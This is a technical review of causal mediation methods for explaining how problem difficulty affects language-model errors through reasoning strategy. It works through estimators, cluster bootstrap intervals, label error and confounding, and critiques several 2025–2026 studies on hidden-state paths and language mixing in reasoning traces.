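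Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a strategy in the models' activations. They used GPT-4o to score exam questions from 0 (needs only memory) to 1 (needs reasoning). They then averaged the hidden states at the last token of the questions in each group and subtracted the memory average from the reasoning average, which gave a direction from "memory" to "reasoning". The questions' positions along this direction ranked them much as GPT-4o's scores did, with Spearman correlations of 0.84 in LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 in Mistral-7B.

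Steering LLaMA3-8B by adding the direction to its activations also raised its accuracy on the reasoning questions from 24.2% to 33.5%. The treatment in this experiment was steering rather than difficulty.

However, the direction is seriously limited as a measure of M because it can't distinguish between runs of the same question. GPT-4o scored each question rather than each run, and the hidden state comes from the end of the question, before the software samples any tokens. The state is therefore the same in every run of that question, whether the model goes on to calculate or guess. A probe for a run's strategy needs hidden states from the trace and labels for individual runs.

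Another approach summarises how the hidden states move, without using strategy labels. Gjølbye and colleagues recorded the states every ten tokens and calculated directness, which is the distance between the first and last states divided by the length of the path between them. They also measured how much the bending of the path varies.

Directness depends heavily on trace length, and longer traces look less direct even if nothing else about them changes. A random walk of n equal steps typically ends about √n steps from where it started, so its directness is about 1/√n, or 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.05 after 400. Gjølbye and colleagues therefore regressed directness on the logarithm of trace length and analysed the residuals, which reversed the sign of directness's correlation with difficulty. Two of the three alternative corrections they tried gave directness results that did not agree with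 this one.

Correcting for trace length may also remove part of the indirect effect in a mediation analysis, because strategy affects length. Directness also does not identify a strategy, since careful calculation and a confident guess might both produce a direct path. It varies mainly between problems. For the model with the most runs, differences between problems accounted for about 80% of the variation on programming tasks, which leaves little variation between runs of the same problem.

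### Trace, latent state or amount of computation?

These measures reflect a disagreement about what a model's reasoning consists of. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) compares three candidates: the written trace, the path of the hidden (latent) states, and the amount of sequential computation. Asking a model to reason in writing usually changes all three, so better answers don't show which change helped.

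Wang argues that researchers should study latent states by default because written traces often leave out what determined the answer. Probes can predict from hidden states whether an answer will be correct before the text makes it clear, and steering a few internal features can improve accuracy without a written trace. Wang concedes that many of these interventions were not matched for computation, and that a probe alone doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe finds.

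The evidence that a trace shows how a model reached its answer is strongest when the answer must come from the trace, as when a separate program executes the written steps. Kudo and colleagues found such evidence in ordinary traces too. On a two-step puzzle, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B recovered the final answer, a single digit, 18% of the time before the trace began and 100% of the time once the model was writing it. Copying in hidden states from a run on another puzzle changed the answer only if those states came from where the model was producing the answer or had just written a value it needed. The model seems to work out the answer as it writes. But the models solved nearly all of these puzzles, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs that end in errors.

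The view that intermediate text helps by adding computation rests partly on experiments, cited by Wang, in which meaningless tokens replaced the text and kept much of the benefit on some tasks. Sampling more answers or searching for longer also improves accuracy. Wang objects that the amount of computation can't explain why changing particular internal features alters the answer.

Wang proposes six conditions to separate the candidates. One is an unchanged baseline. Two change the content of the trace or the hidden states, and each has a control that uses the same amount of computation without the relevant change. The last only adds computation. Wang's experiments used accuracy as the outcome and the type of intervention, rather than difficulty, as the treatment. The best method depended on the task. When total computation was equal, interventions on hidden states led by 1.9 points on school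 mathematics, while only adding computation led by 3.4 points on MATH. Interventions on the trace led by 2.3 points on questions that draw on several documents, but that task's set-up required a written plan. No method clearly led on programming. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's title makes.

The three candidates are not fully separate causes. Hidden states produce each token of the trace, and the trace then influences later hidden states. Researchers can run a mediation analysis without settling the dispute, but they have to state what M records. If M is a label read from the trace, then anything the hidden states do without affecting that label counts as part of the direct effect. If shortcuts also involve less computation, the indirect effect includes the harm from computing less.

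### What mislabelled strategies do

*Practical challenges in mediation analysis* notes that measurement error in the mediator has received much less discussion than confounding. Such error can have a large effect. In the previous section's example, the model takes shortcuts on 20% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones. On hard problems, it gets 20% wrong when it calculates and 60% wrong when it takes a shortcut.

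If a judge mislabels a random 10% of runs, the recorded use of shortcuts is 26% on easy problems and 58% on hard ones, a difference of 32 points instead of 40. The recorded error rates on hard problems also move closer together, to 25.7% for runs labelled as calculation and 57.2% for those labelled as shortcuts, because each group now contains some runs from the other. The estimated total indirect effect is therefore 0.32 × 31.5 = 10.1 points instead of 16. The total effect of 37 points doesn't depend on the labels, so the estimated direct effect rises by the same amount as the indirect effect falls.

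| Labels | Natural direct effect | Total indirect effect | Proportion mediated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 21.0 | 16.0 | 43% |
| 10% wrong at random | 26.9 | 10.1 | 27% |
| 20% wrong at random | 31.4 | 5.6 | 15% |
| Half of the wrong answers reached by calculation labelled as shortcuts | 15.4 | 21.6 | 58% |

*Effect estimation in the presence of a misclassified binary mediator* (2024) cites earlier findings that random errors in a two-valued mediator also make the estimated direct effect too large and the indirect effect too small.

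The last row of the table shows the effect of label errors that depend on whether the answer is right. A judge that sees a wrong answer may mislabel calculation as a shortcut. In this example, it mislabels only 2% of easy runs and 4% of hard ones, yet the estimated indirect effect rises by more than a third. Mislabeling failed shortcuts as calculation would lower the estimate. Errors that depend on difficulty can also bias it in either direction. For example, if the judge mislabels calculation as a shortcut more often on hard problems, shortcuts will seem to increase with difficulty even in a model that uses them equally often on easy and hard problems.

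Noise in the difficulty score tends to bias the mediated effect in the opposite direction from noise in the strategy label. In simulations with continuous variables, *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* found that random error in the treatment made the mediated effect look too large. When the score is noisy, the strategy carries extra information about the problem's true difficulty, so the regression attributes some of difficulty's direct effect to the strategy. A study with noisy scores and noisy labels could therefore overestimate or underestimate the mediated effect.

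If the judge mislabels strategies at random with a known error rate e, researchers can calculate the true share of shortcuts as (recorded share − e) / (1 − 2e). For the hard problems above, this gives the correct share, (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.60. Applying the formula separately to right and wrong answers recovers the model's error rate for each strategy. Researchers can estimate e by checking a random sample of the labels by hand, with enough right and wrong answers at each difficulty to see whether the judge's error rate differs between them.

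## How are the effects and their uncertainty estimated?

Suppose researchers choose 250 easy and 250 hard problems and run a model eight times on each. They record the results in a table with 4,000 rows, one per run. The columns hold the problem's name, its difficulty X, the strategy label M, the error indicator Y and covariates such as the topic.

Suppose the table matches the running example exactly, so that the estimates can be checked against known answers. The model takes shortcuts in 20% of easy runs and 60% of hard ones. On easy problems, it gets 5% wrong when it calculates and 15% wrong when it takes a shortcut. On hard problems, these error rates are 20% and 60%. If the strategy causes these differences, the total indirect effect is 16 percentage points, the pure indirect effect is 4 and the natural direct effect is 21.

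### Multiplying two coefficients

The traditional method fits two linear regressions:

M = i₁ + aX

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM

Here a is the change in shortcut use when difficulty rises, and b is the change in errors when a run takes a shortcut. The estimated indirect effect is a × b, and the estimated direct effect is c′. *A General Approach to Causal Mediation Analysis* (Imai, Keele and Tingley, 2010) shows that a × b is a valid estimate of the natural indirect effect if sequential ignorability holds, the relations are linear, and difficulty does not interact with strategy.

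Our example violates the last condition. A shortcut adds 10 points to the error rate on easy problems and 40 on hard ones, but the second regression estimates a single value of b, a weighted average of 28 points. The estimated indirect effect is therefore 0.40 × 28 = 11.2 points, although the effect is 4 points on easy problems and 16 on hard ones. The weights depend on which problems the researchers included. With three hard problems for every easy one, the estimate for the same model would be 13.8 points.

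Adding an interaction term, dXM, to the second regression solves this problem. Then b is 10 points and d is 30 points. The pure indirect effect is a × b = 4 points, and the total indirect effect is a × (b + d) = 16 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives this product form for any mediator with two values. *Causal organic indirect and direct effects* (2019) extends it to yes-or-no outcomes, as long as the effects are differences in risk. If there are covariates, researchers have to calculate the product within each group of runs with the same covariate values and then average the products.

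Multiplying the coefficients fails when the outcome is yes-or-no and the coefficients come from logistic regressions. Researchers usually use logistic regression for such outcomes because it keeps predicted probabilities between 0 and 1, but its coefficients measure changes in log odds. In our example, raising the difficulty multiplies the odds of a shortcut by 6, and on hard problems a shortcut multiplies the odds of an error by 6, so both coefficients are ln 6 = 1.79. Their product, 3.2, is not in percentage points and has no useful interpretation.

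Imai and colleagues measured the error in the product of coefficients by simulating data with a continuous mediator, a yes-or-no outcome and a true indirect effect of 10.6 percentage points. They took the outcome coefficient from a probit regression (a close relative of logistic regression). With 1,000 observations, the product was too high by 0.180 on average, so reading it as a probability would give an indirect effect of about 29 percentage points. With 50 observations the bias was 0.213, so collecting more data hardly helps.

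In logistic models, the direct and indirect effects also fail to sum to the total effect. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) used steering as the treatment, pushing Google's Gemma 3 27B towards higher or lower confidence. The outcome was whether the model declined to answer, not whether it made errors. The mediators were the shift of confidence from the option of abstaining to the real answers, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The total effect was −0.82 in log odds, but the two indirect effects (−0.55 and −0.22) and the direct effect (−0.32) sum to −1.09.

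Kumaran and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that the relative contributions are still interpretable. The first path probably matters more than the second. But they also report that the two paths account for 93.3% of the total effect. This can't mean that only 6.7% is direct, since the direct effect of −0.32 is 39% of the total effect of −0.82.

The pure and total indirect effects on the error rate can also differ when a logistic regression finds no interaction, because the regression tests for interaction on the log-odds scale. Suppose a shortcut multiplied the odds of an error by 3.35 on both easy and hard problems. The regression would find no interaction, but the error rate would rise by 10 points on easy problems (from 5% to 15%) and by 26 points on hard ones (from 20% to 46%).

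### Simulating the missing combination

Imai and colleagues avoid these problems by predicting errors directly, including for hard problems with the strategies from easy ones. Their method works with almost any pair of regressions:

1. Fit a strategy model, which predicts the chance of a shortcut from difficulty and the covariates. Fit an error model, which predicts the chance of an error from difficulty, strategy, their interaction and the covariates.
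2. Draw a new set of coefficients for both models from a normal distribution centred on the estimates, with a spread that reflects their uncertainty.
3. For every run in the table, simulate the strategy it would use on an easy problem and on a hard one.
4. Predict its chance of an error for each combination of difficulty and simulated strategy, such as a hard problem with the easy-problem strategy.
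5. Average each prediction over all runs and subtract the averages to get the direct and indirect effects.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about 1,000 times. The median of the results is the estimate, and the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

When the strategy has only two possible values, step 3 needs no random draws because researchers can average the predictions, weighted by the probability of each strategy. This calculation applies the mediation formula using regression estimates. When both regression models are logistic, *Exact parametric causal mediation analysis for a binary outcome* (2018) gives closed-form formulas for the effects and their approximate standard errors.

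Imai and colleagues also describe a version that replaces step 2 with a bootstrap, which resamples the data and refits both models each time. It is slower but allows models with no simple set of coefficients, such as flexible curves. Flexible curves are useful when M is a number rather than a label, such as the length of the trace, because errors may not rise or fall in a straight line with it. In one of their simulations, with 500 observations and a continuous outcome, the mediator had a strongly curved effect and the true indirect effect was 4.4. The product of linear coefficients had the wrong sign, averaging about −2.3. Adding a squared term made the estimate slightly worse, at −2.8, while a flexible curve gave 3.9.

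### Weighting the runs instead

Researchers can also estimate the missing error rate without any model of errors. They reweight the runs on hard problems so that the mix of strategies matches the mix on easy problems. Each run's weight is the probability of its strategy on easy problems divided by the probability of that strategy on hard ones. In our example, the weight is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for calculation and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for a shortcut.

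Out of 100 hard runs, 40 calculate and make 8 errors, and 60 take a shortcut and make 36. Weighting the calculating runs by 2 and the shortcut runs by 1/3 makes them count as 80 and 20 runs, with 8 × 2 + 36/3 = 28 errors in total, which gives the expected error rate of 28%. If difficulty depends on the covariates, for example because most of the hard problems are about geometry, the weights need another factor to balance the topics.

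Weighting helps when errors depend on many things in ways that are hard to model, but the choice of strategy is easier to predict. It works badly when a strategy that is common at one difficulty level is very rare at the other. Suppose the language model calculated on 80% of easy problems but only 2% of hard ones. Among 1,000 hard runs, the 20 that calculate would each have a weight of 40 and together make up 80% of the weighted total, so a few lucky answers could change the result substantially. Predictions from an error model give steadier estimates in that case, partly because they assume that the error model's form is right where there are few data.

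*Causal mediation analysis* (2021) compares simple estimators with more robust ones that combine prediction and weighting. A doubly robust estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either of its two models is correct. To compute it when they have randomised difficulty, researchers use the error model to predict how often each run on an easy problem would fail on a hard problem with the same strategy, and average the predictions. They then add the weighted average of the differences between actual and predicted errors in the runs on hard problems.

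For example, suppose the error model omits the interaction term. On hard problems, it predicts 27.2% errors for calculation and 55.2% for shortcuts, instead of 20% and 60%. The average prediction with the easy-problem mix of strategies is then 0.8 × 27.2 + 0.2 × 55.2 = 32.8%, when the correct value is 28%. The weighted correction is 0.8 × (20 − 27.2) + 0.2 × (60 − 55.2) = −4.8 points, which brings the estimate back to 28%. If the error model had been right and the weights wrong, the actual and predicted errors would have agreed on average, so the wrong weights would not have biased the estimate.

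Such estimators are most useful when there are many covariates and nobody knows the right form for the regressions. Some researchers combine them with machine learning, fitting the models on one part of the data and applying them to another. All runs on the same problem should then go into the same part, or the models can memorise the problem. With two difficulty levels, two strategies and no covariates, these estimators are unnecessary because every method that allows for interaction gives the same estimates.

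### How much information 4,000 runs contain

A model that fails a problem once will probably fail it again, so eight runs on one problem tell us less than single runs on eight problems. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is the share of the variation in results that lies between problems, and it is 0 if runs on the same problem are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are all identical. The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the cost as a design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a paper on cultural values in language models, applies to repeated answers:

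design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

where n is the number of runs per problem. With eight runs and a correlation of 0.5, it is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5. The 4,000 runs therefore carry as much information about an average error rate as 4,000/4.5, or about 890, independent runs. Standard errors are √4.5 = 2.1 times as large as a naive calculation suggests. For the total effect of 37 points, the margin of error is about 5.2 points instead of 2.4.

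More runs per problem would help little. Sixteen runs per problem would double the compute but raise the effective sample size only from 890 to about 940, and no number of runs could raise it above 500/0.5 = 1,000. Doubling the number of problems instead would raise it to about 1,780.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust to how correlated the runs on the same problem are. Runs on a problem count as one observation if they all agree and as separate observations if they are unrelated.

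The design effect for an average doesn't apply directly to an indirect effect, which combines two comparisons. Estimating the effect of difficulty on strategy involves comparing different problems, unless each problem has an easy and a hard version. Estimating the effect of strategy on errors also uses differences between runs of the same problem. Strategies and errors can also have different intraclass correlations. In the study by Gjølbye and colleagues, whose outcome is the shape of the hidden-state path, variation between problems dominates the indirect-effect estimate, so extra runs would not have made up for a small set of problems.

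### The cluster bootstrap

The cluster bootstrap deals with all of this without a separate formula for each effect:

1. Draw 250 easy problems and 250 hard ones at random from the original sets, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, include all eight of its runs. If a problem comes up twice, include its runs twice.
3. Refit the strategy model and the error model on the new table, and calculate the effects again.
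4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 at least 1,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of each effect as its 95% confidence interval.

Kumaran and colleagues used a cluster bootstrap with 1,000 repetitions, resampling whole questions together with their results at every steering strength. An ordinary bootstrap resamples single runs, so it would treat the 4,000 rows as independent and give intervals that are too narrow. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a cluster bootstrap for this reason.

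A bootstrap cluster sometimes needs to contain more than one problem. If researchers made each hard problem by adding digits or an irrelevant equation to an easy one, they should resample the two versions together. The same applies to problems that have the same structure but different names or numbers. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) resamples whole logical structures for its larger problems. Its 24 smallest problems are relabelled versions of only three structures, too few clusters for a bootstrap, so the paper resamples those problems individually and states that the resulting intervals don't apply to other structures.

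### Resampling models, judges and prompts

A bootstrap over problems measures how much the estimate would change with another sample of similar problems, with everything else held fixed. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), a study of reasoning under token limits, resamples questions within groups of the same subject and difficulty. It keeps its data processing and choice of statistical model the same, and describes its intervals as conditional on those choices.

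Researchers should keep the language model fixed when a claim is about that model alone. If the claim is about language models in general, the models are a sample too, and researchers should resample them, keeping closely related models together. Most studies have too few models for this. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters, and reports that with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% have an actual rate of 8% to 12%. Resampling five models can't support a general claim, so a study of that size should report each model separately.

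The same reasoning applies to prompts. Researchers who tried, say, thirty wordings can estimate how much the indirect effect varies between them by drawing wordings at random along with the problems. They can't estimate that variation from a single wording, whatever statistical method they use.

Strategy labels add uncertainty because the judge makes mistakes. When researchers correct for these mistakes using an error rate estimated from hand-checked labels, they should resample those labels and recalculate the rate in every repetition. Otherwise the interval will leave out the uncertainty in the error rate. The same applies to difficulty scores based on other models' success rates. With two or three judges, repeating the whole analysis with each judge's labels is more informative than drawing judges at random.

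### Three kinds of confidence interval

A normal-theory interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The quasi-Bayesian interval comes from the simulation method above, with coefficients drawn from a normal distribution. The percentile bootstrap resamples the data. Kim (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation in Linear Models*, compared them on simulated data with a known truth. Each data set had 300 observations, and there were 1,000 data sets for each of four shapes of random variation. Coverage is the share of data sets in which the interval contains the true effect, and it should be 95%. The table gives the lowest and highest coverage over the four shapes:

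| Interval | Pure indirect effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-theory | 94.4–95.6% | 93.5–95.5% |
| Quasi-Bayesian | 94.4–95.6% | 95.4–97.0% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 93.9–95.7% | 95.3–96.8% |

With 1,000 data sets, chance alone can move a coverage figure by more than a percentage point, so the differences here give little reason to prefer one method. The normal-theory interval did worse when Kim set the indirect effect to zero. A 5% test based on it should wrongly detect an effect in 5% of data sets, but it did so in only 1.6%. The product of two estimates does not follow a normal distribution when one of them is close to zero, so the interval is too wide and the test will also miss weak indirect effects.

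Kim's mediator and outcome were continuous and the observations were independent, so the good coverage may not extend to right-or-wrong answers with several runs per problem. Kim's own estimator gave much shorter intervals when the random variation was far from normal, but in one test its coverage of the pure indirect effect fell to 80% when the variance was 35% larger in the treated group. The variance of right-or-wrong answers depends on the error rate and is almost four times as large at 44% errors as at 7%.

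*Position* (2025) argues against normal-theory intervals for language models tested on fewer than a few hundred items, and finds that they can also fail when the questions come in clusters. For a table like ours, with hundreds of problems, the percentile cluster bootstrap is a sensible default because it accounts for the clustering and does not assume that the product is normally distributed. The quasi-Bayesian method is faster, but the distribution in step 2 has to use clustered standard errors, or the intervals will be too narrow.

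### An unstable proportion

The proportion mediated is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, so it is unstable when the total effect is near zero. Suppose the estimated indirect effect is 2 points and the estimated total effect is 4, with a confidence interval for the total effect from −1 to 9. The estimated proportion is 50%. If the indirect effect stayed at 2 points, a total effect of 0.5 would make the proportion 400%, and a total effect of −0.5 would make it −400%. Some bootstrap samples will have a positive total effect and others a negative one, which makes the percentiles of the proportion hard to interpret. The same problem arises when a model is nearly perfect at both difficulty levels, because its errors barely increase and the total effect is therefore close to zero.

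Imai and colleagues give an example from a randomised trial in which the treatment was a workshop for unemployed people. The mediator was confidence in looking for a job, and the outcome was working more than 20 hours a week six months later. The total effect was 6.1 percentage points, with an interval from −0.6 to 12.8. The proportion mediated was 5.8%, with an interval from −10.4% to 30.0%, so confidence could account for almost none of the effect or nearly a third of it. The indirect effect through confidence was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 1.2, so it is clearly small even though the proportion is very uncertain.

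Researchers should report the direct, indirect and total effects in percentage points, each with its interval. They can add the proportion mediated when the interval for the total effect is well away from zero.

### Narrow intervals and confounding

Confidence intervals measure sampling error, not bias from hidden confounders. Suppose the model misreads the question in 44% of runs on hard problems and always fails those runs, whichever strategy it uses, but succeeds in all the others. Suppose also that it takes a shortcut in 36 of every 44 runs with a misreading, but in only 24 of every 56 without one. Shortcuts then have a 60% error rate (36 out of 60) and calculation a 20% error rate (8 out of 40), as in our table.

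Every method described above that allows for interaction would estimate a total indirect effect of 16 points, although the strategy has no effect on hard problems. The doubly robust estimator would also fail, because it protects against badly specified regressions but not against a variable missing from the table. Using ten times as many problems would shrink the confidence interval to about a third of its width but leave it centred on 16 points. Imai and colleagues consider a mediation analysis incomplete without a calculation of how much hidden confounding would overturn the result.

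## What have analyses of recorded runs found?

No published study appears to have estimated how much of the effect of difficulty on errors passes through the reasoning strategy. Gjølbye and colleagues relate difficulty to changes in strategy, but their outcome is the shape of the path the hidden states follow. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* uses correctness as its outcome, but its treatment is fine-tuning rather than difficulty. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, measured difficulty, the language of the reasoning trace and accuracy, but did not estimate a mediated effect. These analyses mostly used small, openly available models, and the strongest models of 2026 may behave differently.

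### Changes of strategy on programming problems

Gjølbye and colleagues matched six reasoning models, which had learned to write long traces, with ordinary chat models from the same families. They adjusted the directness of each hidden-state path for trace length, then calculated its correlation with the problem's Rasch difficulty, separately for each model and for programming, mathematics and logic. In programming, the median correlation was 0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the chat models. The medians were 0.05 and −0.11 in mathematics, and 0.26 and 0.24 in logic.

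The mediation analysis covers only programming, where the two groups differ most. Its mediator is the rate at which a trace explicitly abandons one approach for another, according to the three judge models. This rate counts changes of strategy but does not record which strategies the model used. The researchers multiplied two regression coefficients to get the indirect effect and divided it by the total link between difficulty and directness. They did the same for other behaviours, including expressions of doubt and verification of results:

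| Model | Training in reasoning | Changes of strategy | Expressions of doubt | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 98% | −24% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 91% | −32% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 145% | 141% | −7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 135% | 127% | −9% |
| QwQ-32B | Example traces, then reinforcement learning | 28% | 12% | −27% |
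| Phi-4-Reasoning | Traces from o3-mini | 30% | −6% | 85% |

The confidence intervals for changes of strategy and expressions of doubt exclude zero for the four models that learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces. For QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning, the intervals for changes of strategy include zero. The four models that learned from DeepSeek-R1, which have the high percentages, may have picked up the same habits of phrasing from it, so they are not four independent confirmations.

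R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B are the same size and have the same ordinary counterpart, which makes them useful to compare. Difficulty and directness correlate about equally strongly in both (0.40 and 0.41), but changes of strategy account for 145% of the link in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 28% in QwQ-32B. Unless the judges failed to recognise QwQ-32B's changes of strategy, the link can be just as strong when such changes explain little of it.

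*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that models generate hypotheses at a higher rate on harder MATH problems and in longer traces. This is separate evidence that difficulty affects strategy in mathematics, but it doesn't show that the extra hypotheses affect the answer.

### Percentages above 100

A figure of 145% means that if the total link is scaled to 100, the indirect effect is 145 and the direct effect is −45. Among problems on which the model changes strategy equally often, paths are less direct on the harder ones. The positive indirect effect outweighs this, presumably because the model changes strategy more often on harder problems and paths are more direct in traces with more changes.

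We can't add the percentages for different behaviours. In R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the percentages for changes of strategy and expressions of doubt total 180%. A model often writes that something looks wrong just before it tries another approach, so the two percentages probably overlap. If a third factor drives both behaviours, such as the number of dead ends a problem contains, each will look like a mediator even if neither affects the path.

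### Do the changes of strategy cause the link?

The link between difficulty and directness appears early in the trace. When Gjølbye and colleagues recalculated the correlation in programming from only the first tenth of each trace, it was within 0.05 of the final correlation in all six reasoning models. Changes of strategy occur throughout the trace, so most come too late to have created the link, though early changes could have contributed.

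The researchers also divided programming traces into windows of 100 tokens and compared those with many changes of strategy to those with few. Directness differed slightly between the two groups in five of seven models. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which has the highest percentage in the table, showed no detectable difference.

Another difficulty is that the mediator and the outcome come from the same text. The judges look for sentences such as "Let me try a different approach", and the model computes its hidden states while it writes those sentences. The wording alone could change the path, even if the model kept using the same procedure.

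The adjustment for trace length matters even more, because it reverses the sign of the correlation. In the reasoning models, the median correlation on programming problems is −0.73 without the adjustment and +0.41 with it. The percentages in the table are therefore shares of a positive correlation that appears only after the adjustment. Holding length constant may also remove part of the indirect effect.

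Length would also be hard to adjust for if the outcome were errors. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones. On questions that a model solved only some of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the average correct one or slightly shorter, and it fell when the trace was much shorter or much longer. A regression with a single linear term for length would miss this pattern.

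### Errors in the same data

Gjølbye and colleagues also split their traces by whether the answer was correct. For the reasoning models on programming problems, the median correlation between difficulty and directness was 0.40 among correct traces and 0.10 among incorrect ones. The shape of the path is therefore somehow related to success. But the hard problems a model solves are unrepresentative, and may differ from the others in ways that also affect the path. The comparison can't show whether a less direct path leads to errors, or whether changing strategy prevents them.

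The researchers publicly released about three terabytes of traces and hidden states, indexed by problem, model and run. Others could use these data for a closer test by labeling the strategies, marking the answers and repeating the analysis with leave-one-out difficulty scores as the treatment and errors as the outcome.

### The model's encoding of difficulty

Another possible mediator is the information about difficulty that a model encodes before it starts to write. Gjølbye and colleagues trained a probe to predict difficulty from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then calculated the ratio of the variation in directness that the predicted difficulty explains to the variation that the actual difficulty score explains. A ratio near 0 would mean that the encoding explains almost nothing, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it explains as much as the score.

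For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the ratio was 0.17 in programming (confidence interval 0.001 to 3.16) and 5.05 in mathematics (0.75 to 371). The researchers also report negative proportions mediated, −38% and −137%, and conclude that the encoding does not mediate the link. The intervals are too wide to support that conclusion. Both include 1, so the encoding could explain as much as the score does. The mathematics interval is so wide because the ratio's denominator is close to zero. Difficulty and directness correlate at only about 0.17 in this model, so difficulty explains roughly 3% of the variation, and in some bootstrap samples it will explain almost none.

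In another test, the researchers deleted nearly all the information about difficulty that a linear probe could find in the recorded hidden states. In programming this meant removing three directions, and the correlation between difficulty and directness went from 0.4829 to 0.4828. This is also weak evidence, because the hidden states have 3,584 dimensions and removing three will usually change the distances between them very little. The researchers also deleted the information after the runs had finished, so the test can't show how the model would have reasoned without it.

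The researchers steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B while it was running by pushing its hidden states along the difficulty direction at nine strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations. They did the same with a random direction and one perpendicular to the difficulty direction. The correlation between difficulty and directness ranged from 0.36 to 0.53 with the difficulty direction, from 0.26 to 0.43 with the random one and from 0.32 to 0.49 with the perpendicular one. It showed no steady trend with any of the three directions.

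At a steering strength of zero, the three conditions should give the same correlation, but they gave 0.53, 0.37 and 0.32. Chance alone can therefore move the correlation by about 0.2, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller effect.

In another experiment, researchers took directions associated with the labelled behaviours in one model, used them to steer a second model, and measured its accuracy. Neither accuracy nor the behaviours changed consistently. Because the steering didn't reliably change the behaviours, which were the mediator, the result can't show whether they affect errors.

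### Mixing languages in the trace

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, by Lin and Jurgens, studies an outcome closer to the one we want to explain. They fine-tuned three reasoning models on six kinds of task in seven languages, then gave each model 600 questions per language. The mediator is a set of measures of how a trace mixes languages, such as which language dominates, how often the language changes, and whether a judge model rates the foreign terms as accurate. They treat the whole set as one mediator because some measures are undefined when a trace contains only one language.

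The models answered the same questions with and without fine-tuning, so Lin and Jurgens could use the language mixing observed in each condition instead of predicting it. They fitted a logistic regression for whether an answer was correct and estimated the total indirect effect. This is the fine-tuned model's accuracy minus the accuracy it would have if it mixed languages as it did before fine-tuning. A positive effect means that the change in language mixing reduced errors.

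For the four tasks that used examples of reasoning, the mediated effects were all within 0.05 percentage points of zero, and their intervals included zero. Fine-tuning on these examples hardly changed how the models mixed languages. A mediated effect requires such a change, so these results are weak evidence about whether language mixing affects the answers.

The other two tasks trained the models to translate into English. Translating exam questions had a mediated effect of 0.14 points (interval 0.04 to 0.25), and translating general sentences had a larger one of 0.56 points (interval 0.34 to 0.80). But for general sentences, the direct effect was −0.63 points and the total effect was −0.08 points (interval −1.08 to 0.85). Dividing 0.56 by −0.08 would give a proportion mediated of −700%. None of the six tasks had a total effect clearly different from zero.

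The average of 0.56 points also combines very different results from different models. For general translation, the mediated effect was 2.22 points in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (interval 1.79 to 2.75), −0.18 in Phi-4-Reasoning (interval −0.34 to −0.05), and −0.14 in Qwen3-8B, where the interval included zero. Across languages, the effect ranged from −0.61 points for Hindi to 1.46 for Yoruba. Fine-tuning on general translation therefore seems to help through language mixing mainly in one model and in languages with little training data.

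Lin and Jurgens chose the fine-tuning task, so nothing about a run could influence the treatment, but the language mixing was up to the model. Their regression allows for differences between questions, but not for what goes wrong in a particular run. If a model misunderstands a question written in Yoruba, it may choose the wrong English terms and give the wrong answer. The judge would then rate the mixing as inaccurate, and the regression would attribute the wrong answer to the mixing, an error that the narrow intervals do not account for.

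### Harder problems with fewer errors

Shafique and Marchisio tested models in eight languages on PolyMath, a multilingual set of mathematics problems at four levels of difficulty. The prompts told the models to reason and answer in the language of the problem. On the easiest problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B usually did so. At the next level it almost completely stopped doing so in several languages, and in three of them it also made fewer errors:

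| Language | Traces in the requested language, low difficulty | Traces in the requested language, medium difficulty | Errors, low difficulty | Errors, medium difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9% | 1.6% | 52.5% | 49.1% |
| Swahili | 89.9% | 1.9% | 95.5% | 64.3% |
| Telugu | 99.2% | 11.7% | 77.1% | 58.1% |

Shafique and Marchisio suggest that the model solves more problems because it shifts to a language it handles better. If so, difficulty has a negative indirect effect on errors, through the language of the trace, that outweighs the direct effect. For Swahili, the total effect is −31.2 points. If the model would make at least as many errors on medium problems as on easy ones when it kept reasoning in Swahili, the direct effect is zero or positive, so the total indirect effect must be −31.2 points or lower.

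That condition may not hold, because the low level covers school mathematics and the medium level covers high-school and university mathematics. School problems often describe a situation in words, while more advanced ones rely more on symbols. A model with poor Swahili might therefore find the medium problems easier to understand, which would make the direct effect negative too.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* gives the suggestion some support. It found that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high when English dominated the trace as when the prompt's language did. This association could be confounded in the same ways as the mediated effects.

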